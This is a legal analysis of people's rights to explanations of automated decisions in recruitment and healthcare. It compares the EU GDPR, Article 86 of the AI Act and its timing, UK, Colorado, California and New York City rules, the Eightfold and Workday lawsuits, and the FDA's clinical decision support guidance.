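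Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not the decision was solely automated. The Court indicated that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile itself. By the same reasoning, a job applicant should be able to get her score from a hiring system, and a patient any output about her that a diagnostic system has stored. They could then check the data for mistakes, but the data alone would not show how the system had reached its result.

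### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the controller's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies where the information includes other people's personal data.

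This lets a neutral body compare the explanation with what the company really did, which an affected person can seldom do. For example, an official could test an employer's model with altered applications. But the judgment does not set out a method for such a check, and an authority that receives only documents could miss a false explanation of a neural network. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the final Austrian decision in CK's favour, and left the Vienna court to decide what the company still had to tell her.

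### Drivers for Uber and Ola

The nearest European cases to hiring involve drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In April 2023, before either credit judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers, most of them British, under Articles 15 and 22. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. It treated the closures as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them.

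The court also ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares, and Ola to explain its use of "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. Both companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets. The court considered that claim disproportionate, given how much the decisions affected the drivers.

Losing an account is closer to being dismissed than to being rejected for a job, and a significant effect is easier to show when someone already earns a living through the app. But Recital 71 expressly mentions automated recruitment, so job applicants should have little trouble showing a significant effect either. They will find it harder to prove that nobody seriously considered their application, because the employer holds the evidence. The Uber ruling suggests that an employer cannot defeat such a claim just by saying that it has human reviewers.

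A separate EU directive on platform work will give people who work through digital platforms a right to an explanation of decisions that automated systems take or support. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive does not cover ordinary job applicants.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's own right to explanation does not require a decision to be solely automated. The text, as it stands in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a page run by the European Commission, has four main elements:

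- **Who may ask.** Any person about whom a deployer has made a decision on the basis of the system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Whom they ask.** The deployer. A rejected applicant would ask the employer, not the company that built the software.
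- **Which systems.** High-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure.
- **What they get.** "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The affected person only has to believe they were harmed, which helps applicants who suspect discrimination but cannot yet prove it. It is less clear how much the deployer must have relied on the output. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. That word appears in a recital of the AI Act but not in Article 86. An applicant whose recruiter treated the score as one consideration among several therefore seems to have a right to an explanation under the article but not under the recital. As with the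 GDPR, the binding text and the recital differ on a point that could decide many cases.

What an explanation under Article 86 must contain is also open to dispute. An employer might write, "Our software ranked you 212th and we interviewed the top fifty." This describes the system's role and, in a sense, the main element of the decision, but not why the applicant came 212th. BEUC would not accept this explanation. It argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the reading of Article 86, since the provision interpreted in that case also requires "meaningful" information. It also argues that an explanation must let people recognise a breach of their rights, so that they can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. The argument about purpose is persuasive, but the Court was interpreting a duty to explain the "logic involved",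 and those words do not appear in Article 86. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines, including a deadline by which deployers who refuse a request must explain their refusal.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that the GDPR right to an explanation takes precedence whenever it applies. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed Article 86's scope further, because some decisions that a person formally makes now count as solely automated. Article 86 matters most where a person makes a real decision but takes an AI output into account, as probably happens in much of recruitment.

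### Recruitment and health uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk, including software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. A listed tool is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Software that converts CVs into a common format might therefore be exempt, but software that scores applicants could not be, because predicting someone's performance at work is profiling.

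The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems, one defined by product safety law and the other by Annex III, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. Medical device software falls into the first group if the law on medical devices requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that supports diagnosis. Since Article 86 refers only to Annex III, a patient whose hospital uses such software appears to have no right to an explanation under that article, even though the software is high-risk.

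Annex III does include a few uses in health:

- deciding whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, when a public authority does this or has it done on its behalf
- assessing risks and setting prices for individual customers in health and life insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching medical and other emergency services, and triaging emergency patients

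BEUC cites a calculation error that delays a medical examination as an example of harm to health. Article 86 would help the patient only if the error occurred in a system on the Annex III list, such as one for emergency triage. Some listed systems may also be medical devices. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 addresses this overlap only to settle which approval procedure the developer follows. A triage system that is also a medical device would still be "listed in Annex III", so Article 86 should cover it.

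The table sets out the likely position once Article 86 takes effect.

| Decision | GDPR right to explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects an application that nobody reads | Yes | Gives way to the GDPR |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing a score | Only if she draws strongly on the score | Yes, where the GDPR right does not apply |
| A public authority refuses someone a healthcare service with the help of AI | Only if solely automated | Yes, where the GDPR right does not apply |
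| A health insurer sets a customer's premium with the help of AI | Only if solely automated | Yes, where the GDPR right does not apply |
| A private health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment | Only if solely automated | Apparently not |
| A radiologist makes a diagnosis with the help of software | Usually not | Usually not |

The ethical arguments give some justification for leaving out diagnosis, but leaving out an insurer's refusal to pay is harder to defend, since a policyholder can do more with an explanation than a patient can. Patients may have other claims, for example under national rules on consent to treatment, but those rules do not specifically require a doctor to explain an AI output.

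### When Article 86 takes effect

Published guides can give the impression that Article 86 already applies. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that the right applies from 2 August 2026, but it predates the July 2026 amendment, which the EU adopted as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing published after the amendment, still gives that August date as the start for everything that the EU had not postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows 2 December 2027 as the start of the requirements for Annex III systems and has no separate entry for Article 86.

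Article 113 sets the dates from which each part of the Act applies. The European Union kept 2 August 2026 as the general date and postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under product law. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, however, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use Article 86. The Commission took this view in slides it presented to member states in December 2025, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It gave Article 86 as an example of a rule that might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". The slides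 concerned a proposal that tied the start of the rules to the availability of technical standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, but it postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.

The right to explanation in Article 86 probably does not apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that it applies already, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the EU did not postpone the annex. But the exemption for minor tools is in Article 6, which does not apply until that date. Without the exemption, Article 86 would cover more systems now than after December 2027, which the legislators can hardly have intended. A court could still accept the applicant's reading, since the Commission's slides do not bind it.

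Two related duties have also been postponed. Deployers will have to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist a decision about them. Without this notice, an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation. Developers will have to give deployers enough information to interpret the system's output, since an employer may otherwise be unable to explain a decision.

Some applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. An employer that keeps using a CV-ranking tool launched in 2026 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. The recital on this rule covers developers' obligations and certification but not affected persons, so a court might be reluctant to use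 the rule to deny them their rights. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change, since developers update hiring software often. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Until then, applicants in the EU rely mainly on the GDPR, which lets them ask for their data and score. They can also ask for an explanation if they can show that the decision was solely automated.

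### Proposed changes and the British reform

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR itself, in the data-law half of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also clarify that a controller can treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Employers would find it easier to justify automated screening, but applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

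Another proposed change, which might affect explanations more, would let a controller refuse an access request from someone who abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might invoke this against an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. The amendment of July 2026 did not change the GDPR. In the spring, as negotiations on the AI half were beginning, A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* predicted that the data half would follow the ordinary, slower timetable. The existing Article 22 applies unless the EU amends it.

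The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules further. It kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations there no longer need a contract, a specific law or consent for most solely automated decisions, so employers can screen applicants this way more freely. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Organisations must still inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so organisations should not be able to avoid these rules by adding a token reviewer. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

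### Laws outside Europe

Quebec, Brazil and South Korea also give people rights over automated decisions. Quebec's law is perhaps the clearest. Since September 2023, a business that makes a fully automated decision about someone must tell them so and, on request, give the reasons and main factors behind it. Brazil's data protection law entitles people to a review of solely automated decisions and to information about the criteria and procedures. A company may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit it for discrimination. Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to request an explanation of fully automated decisions and refuse those that significantly affect their rights or duties. All three laws concentrate on decisions without human involvement, so a patient whose doctor makes the final diagnosis would gain little from them either.

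## What American law requires in hiring

No federal statute in the United States gives rejected job applicants a general right to know why. By contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Federal discrimination law forbids employers to reject someone because of race, sex, age or disability, but does not require them to disclose their reasons. Applicants who suspect discrimination can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible, or go to court. They may then get to see the employer's records, but it is hard to start either process without evidence.

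Several states and New York City have passed their own laws on hiring software. Most of these laws only require employers to say that they use it. Colorado has gone furthest towards a right to explanation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Its text does not require employers to give reasons for a rejection. The attorney general's draft rules added that requirement, but whether he had the power to add it is open to argument.

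### Which tools the laws cover

Colorado's law applies to many more decisions than the GDPR's right to explanation, which depends on whether software in effect made the decision. It covers any tool that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a minimal factor and affects the result, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person review every output doesn't exempt an employer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who has an AI tool rank several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those near the top. The ranking may count as a material influence even though the manager makes the final choice.

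The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that the attorney general's draft of 6 October presumed such an influence whenever the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it, though an employer could try to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at a hearing on 26 October wanted a test based on reliance instead, because a recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software independently. That can happen, but it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the employer, who can keep interview notes, because a rejected applicant has no way to show what a recruiter relied on.

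Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information. This could become a sizeable gap, because a language model can summarise one CV more favourably than another without scoring either, and the recruiter may never open the originals. One of the law's exclusions applies only if the tool produces no inference that influences the outcome, but another has no such condition.

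California's new regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act also apply from 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". California covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If the manager in the example really considers other evidence and can depart from the ranking, the employer probably owes applicants nothing under those regulations. New York City's rules also limit Local Law 144 to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

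### Notice before use

Before using a covered tool, a Colorado employer must tell people that it will do so and how they can get more information. It can meet this requirement with a prominent public notice near where they apply, such as a link on its careers page. Applicants will then know that the employer uses software, but not necessarily whether the software scored them.

Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment since January 2026, when an amendment to its Human Rights Act took effect. Under an older Illinois law, an employer that uses AI to analyse video interviews must explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and must get the applicant's consent. California's privacy regulations require employers to notify people of an automated hiring tool's purpose, how it works, and their rights to opt out and to ask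 for information. An employer can refuse an opt-out, however, if it uses the tool only to assess how well people would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

Connecticut passed its own act in May 2026. It applies to technology that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, and the National Law Review gives 1 October 2026 as the date it came into force. Guides to the act differ on when employers must start notifying individuals, so software may have been involved in a decision even if the applicant received no notice.

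New York City has enforced a notice requirement since July 2023, longer than any other American jurisdiction. At least ten business days before using a covered tool, an employer must notify candidates who live in the city and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It must also have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These results cannot show how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to publish anything, including that decision.

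An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, gives better evidence that some did. The city's enforcement department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, possibly because applicants who were getting no notice wouldn't have known to complain.

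### Information after a rejection

If a covered tool contributes to a rejection, a Colorado employer has 30 days to send the applicant:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it
- instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct her data and to ask for human review

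An employer could meet the first of these requirements by writing to an applicant, "We did not select you for an interview. Software scored every application, and our recruiter read the fifty that scored highest." The applicant would learn how the process worked, but not why she scored below the top fifty.

The attorney general's drafts would require much more. The August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the letter to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and a reference to the employer's "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. If the reasons include a score, the employer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If they include an inference, the employer would have to identify it. In the draft's example, an applicant is rejected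 because the tool inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and where she lives. The letter would also have to name any fact that led to automatic rejection, including one that triggered a knockout rule. The October draft kept these requirements.

The August draft also requires the explanation to describe the principal reasons accurately, and an employer that cannot do this would be in breach. The letter to the rejected nurse would therefore be unlawful under the draft too. Employers could not lawfully use a hiring tool if neither they nor its developer could work out what drove a rejection. Developers would be expected to provide instructions for finding the main factors behind a particular output.

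But even an accurate letter could give too little detail. Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" is a sufficiently specific statement of reasons. Someone who received it would not know whether she had stayed in her jobs for too short a time or too long, or whether another year would have changed the result. She could learn this from a counterfactual explanation, like the one the European court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

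It is doubtful that the attorney general could require employers to give reasons. Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have made employers state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The legislature replaced that law before it took effect, and the new law requires employers only to describe the decision and the tool's role. A company challenging the rules could argue that the legislature dropped the duty on purpose. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft still went beyond the statute. Fisher Phillips had made the same point about the August draft, including its rules on what employers must tell rejected applicants, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

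The attorney general can reasonably answer that the statute directs him to clarify what the disclosures must contain, and that it says people should receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. A rejection letter that gives no reason arguably doesn't provide meaningful information to the person rejected. But the statute's list of matters the rules may cover includes the types of data and the role of the tool, and does not mention reasons. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could rule for either side.

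The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. If the final rules keep the drafts' wording on principal reasons and survive any challenge, rejected applicants in Colorado will have a stronger claim to an explanation than most applicants in Europe, because they will not have to show that software in effect made the decision.

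### Access and correction

Colorado applicants can ask how to obtain the personal data that the employer used in the decision and correct factual errors in it. The law does not require an employer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, the employer would at least have to show the applicant her score or rank, the inferences about her and all the inputs. If she asked for reconsideration, the employer would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data.

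This could help the applicant scored by the two-input hiring formula if her employment gap was a clerical error, because the employer would have to remove the gap and run the formula again. If the gap was real, she could not use this right to argue that it should not count against her.

California's privacy regulations come closer to a right to explanation than Colorado's statute does. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's logic in enough detail for her to understand how it processed her personal information to produce its output. The employer must also tell her the outcome of the decision and how it used the output to make that decision. The regulations suggest, but do not require, that the employer disclose the output itself and the parameters that generated it. The wording resembles the GDPR's and has a similar weakness, since an employer can avoid the duty by giving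 a person a genuine part in the decision. The employer can also withhold trade secrets.

### Human review

A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for a person to review the decision, but the employer has to agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as the application, and must not simply default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also have access to the principal factors behind that output, though not to source code or model weights, so someone at the employer needs an explanation of the output even if the applicant never gets one.

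The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". A National Law Review article written soon after the law passed asked whether an employer with thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every one, and whether the answer would change if a CV-sorting tool had screened out only fifteen. Under the adopted rules, the answer depends on several factors, including the harm to the applicant, the cost and feasibility of a review, and whether qualified staff are available. An employer that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence. An employer with very many applicants will probably find that evidence more easily than one with fifteen, so the right may be weakest where automated screening affects the most people.

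The reviewer's duties are also uncertain. The August draft gives the example of a shop refusing a customer a credit card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. If an employer could do the same, a review would catch a malfunction but not a tool that works as designed and gives weight to something irrelevant. The example is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that reviewers consider primary evidence. In its favour, the draft would require the reviewer to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, rather than repeat the tool's general logic, and would not allow AI to help with the review.

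An employer has 30 days to send its disclosure and, under the August draft, 45 days to answer a request for data and another 45 to complete a review. An applicant who uses each right in turn could wait four months, and by then the employer has probably filled the job. The draft would have the employer suspend the rejection "where possible" in the meantime, but few employers can keep a job open that long.

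### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A rejected applicant who receives a vague or false explanation cannot sue over it, although she can still bring a discrimination claim under other laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's department as saying it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the law's first financial year, assuming the work would require two-fifths of one extra post.

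With so few staff, the department will struggle to test tools for unfaithful explanations. The law requires employers and developers to keep records for three years, including version numbers where relevant. These records would at least help an investigator work out which version of a tool produced a given score.

Enforcement may also start late. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Employers must still comply from 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks the law, but they may face no penalty at first if they don't.

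### How the main laws compare

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal, so it will not help applicants. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision using other information, such as managers' evaluations or witness interviews. The employer must also notify the worker, name a person to contact and explain how to obtain the data. A dismissed worker usually has more to lose than a rejected applicant, which may justify the difference. But an applicant often finds it harder to guess the reason for a decision because they have never met anyone at the company.

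| Law | When it covers a tool | What an applicant gets | Reasons for a rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, statute | Output materially influences the decision | Notice, the tool's role, correction, human review where commercially reasonable | No |
| Colorado, August and October draft rules | Same | Also any score or inference behind the rejection | Yes, the principal reasons |
| California privacy regulations | Tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, a limited right to opt out, access | Partly, on request: the tool's logic as applied to her |
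| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal only | Nothing | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring | Notice | No |
| Illinois video interview law | AI analyses a recorded interview | Notice, a general description, a request for consent | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Output is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrules a person | Notice, a published bias audit | No |

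California also has employment regulations against discriminatory software, which took effect in October 2025 and apply even if the software only assists a human decision. They don't entitle applicants to an explanation, but an employer's tests for bias, or lack of them, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have some reason to find out what their tools do before an applicant asks.

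### Are match scores consumer reports?

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California court in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that applicants have had some of these rights since long before anyone used AI to screen CVs. The case concerns the 0-to-5 match scores described earlier. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers employment background checks as well as credit reports.

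The law defines a consumer reporting agency, roughly, as a company that regularly collects or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports on them to others. A consumer report is such a company's communication about matters like a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, for use in deciding whether to give them credit, insurance or a job. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports because the company compiles and evaluates information about applicants and sells the result to employers.

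If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining her score. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. After rejecting her, it would have to name the company that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute its accuracy. Eightfold would then usually have 30 days to investigate a dispute. An applicant would see what the employer had seen while she could still object, which no state law in the table guarantees.

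Eightfold has said that it uses data that applicants share or employers provide, and does not scrape social media. The dispute may depend on whether Eightfold or the employer is evaluating applicants. If Eightfold only supplies software that employers use to assess their own applicants, it looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet than a background-check company. The comparison with a background check is much stronger if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere or makes its own assessment of each person. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance saying that the law can cover algorithmic scores about workers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The plaintiffs have not proved their account of how the scores work, and the court has yet to decide whether their reading of the law is correct.

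Victory would not give applicants a right to know why they were rejected. The notice that follows a rejection must state that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and the employer does not have to explain it either. An applicant who asks a reporting agency for her file is entitled to the information in it, except for "risk scores or predictors", so she might have to rely on the employer's copy to see her match score. She could dispute a wrong job title or date, but it is unclear what it would mean for a score of 2 out of 5 to be inaccurate.

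A ruling for the plaintiffs could even reduce what some employers in Colorado have to tell applicants. In an example in the August draft, an employer uses a tool that draws on a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer sends the other 77 the notices that the federal law requires. If it adds information about the tool and the applicants' rights, it does not need to send Colorado's separate disclosure, and the added information does not have to include the principal reasons. If every match score were a consumer report, employers might try to avoid giving reasons this way.

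The federal law's great advantage is that applicants can enforce it themselves. A company that wilfully breaks it can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of any loss. For a platform that scores millions of people, that is a much more serious threat than enforcement by an attorney general's office with two-fifths of a full-time post. Like the federal law, Delaware's amended privacy law regulates the information supplied for a decision. From January 2027, it will put new duties on companies that provide reports for use in significant decisions about residents, whether or not anyone uses AI.

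### What the Workday case can reveal

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday alleges that the company's tools disproportionately reject older, Black or disabled applicants, a claim known as disparate impact. To prove it, the plaintiffs need to compare how different groups fared. The lawsuit does not claim a right to explanation, and the plaintiffs can succeed without learning why the software rejected any one of them.

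In July 2024, the court rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. This makes the developer a party to the case, which affects what applicants can find out. An employer may have no records of how a score came about, but Workday can be required to produce its own.

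On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that its tools affect people differently depending on the employer, but the court held that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. It did not find that the system discriminated or that it had scored everyone concerned. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard a low bar, and Workday can ask the court to reverse the decision once both sides have exchanged evidence. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI and discrimination that it later deleted.

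Two rulings in 2026 dealt with what the plaintiffs may claim. On 6 March the court decided Workday's motion to dismiss parts of a new complaint, which more plaintiffs had joined. On such a motion, a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the order did not change much. In June the court ruled on another motion to dismiss, and Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. After more than three years of litigation, no court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

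In filings of November 2026, Workday disputes that its AI scored the people who have joined the case. The age claim covers applicants who used Workday's platform and were "denied employment recommendations", but someone who receives a standard rejection email cannot know whether software recommended her, advised against her or never assessed her. Workday may be right about many of those who joined. If so, they spent time on the claim because neither Workday nor the employers had told them that the AI had not scored them.

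If the case reaches trial, the plaintiffs' experts could compare a very large number of applicants' outcomes by age. Workday told the court that its software had processed about 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. If the experts found a disparity, Workday could try to prove that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It would then have to justify publicly what the tool measures. Applicants would get this information years after their rejections, and only if the parties do not settle first.

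## What American law requires in medicine

American law requires more explanation in medicine than in hiring, but patients seldom receive it. Developers can keep some diagnostic software out of federal regulation by explaining its recommendations to clinicians, and until 28 December 2026 many must describe their models to hospitals. In some states, patients can find out that a doctor used AI, but no general rule entitles them to know how the AI reached its output. Policyholders have a stronger right to explanation, because health insurers must give specific reasons for refusing a claim. This requirement long predates insurers' use of AI to assess claims.

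### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software, meaning programs that advise health professionals about their patients. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
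2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support software as a device if it fails the test, and does not regulate the rest. The developer of a device may have to show the agency that it is safe and effective before selling it. Congress therefore left the FDA to check models when the doctor cannot, instead of banning those that nobody can explain. This fits London's argument that good evidence of accuracy can take the place of an explanation.

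FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the criteria, recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant
- how they built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
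- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The description of the data should help a doctor judge whether the data represents her own patients, and the study results should show her where the software performs poorly or hasn't been tested. Developers should not omit this information because the software is complex or the details are trade secrets. But the guidance is not binding, and a developer can use any other approach that allows an independent review.

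Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer explains it, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its discussion of this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still has not defined "time-critical". For example, it treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation as time-critical without saying how far ahead the software predicts.

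The guidance gives pairs of examples that show how a small change can turn exempt software into a device.

| The FDA does not intend to regulate software that... | It does regulate software that... |
|---|---|
| predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours |
| drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | analyses the image to produce the findings |
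| suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

Each example on the left produces a single recommendation. The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer the clinician options, but under its 2026 guidance it does not intend to enforce that expectation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

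Software that reads scans cannot qualify, because the first criterion rules out anything that analyses a CT scan, an X-ray, a pathology slide or a photograph of a skin lesion. The FDA points out that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. The exclusion is slightly odd if the aim is to let clinicians check recommendations for themselves, because a radiologist can look at the spot the software flagged, while a doctor can hardly recalculate a risk score based on forty test results. Regulating the software as a device does not give patients an explanation either. The same is true in Europe, where the AI Act regulates most such software but leaves it out of the right to explanation.

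### Whether a neural network can qualify

A neural network might read patients' records and suggest what to do after a routine mammogram. Its developer could publish a full account of the training data and clinical studies but be unable to explain why the network suggested an extra scan for one patient and not for another. The developer could still claim to have followed nearly all of the FDA's recommendations, because most of them concern the system as a whole. The guidance mentions machine learning only as one of the general methods a developer might summarise, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the FDA has not addressed.

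One of the FDA's examples suggests that the developer would fail. It describes software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and not the image. The FDA finds that clinicians cannot tell which information from the record the software considers, or whether the results would apply to their own patients. They also cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The agency concludes that the software is a device because of these defects "taken together", so it is unclear whether the last one would be enough on its own. Elsewhere the guidance says only that knowing how the software applied its logic to the patient "will aid" the clinician.

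The wording of the statute is a better reason to think that data and validation are not enough. A study showing that a model is usually right gives a doctor grounds to rely on it, but the fourth criterion requires that she not have to rely on it primarily. To reach her own judgment about a particular patient, she needs information about that patient that she can assess.

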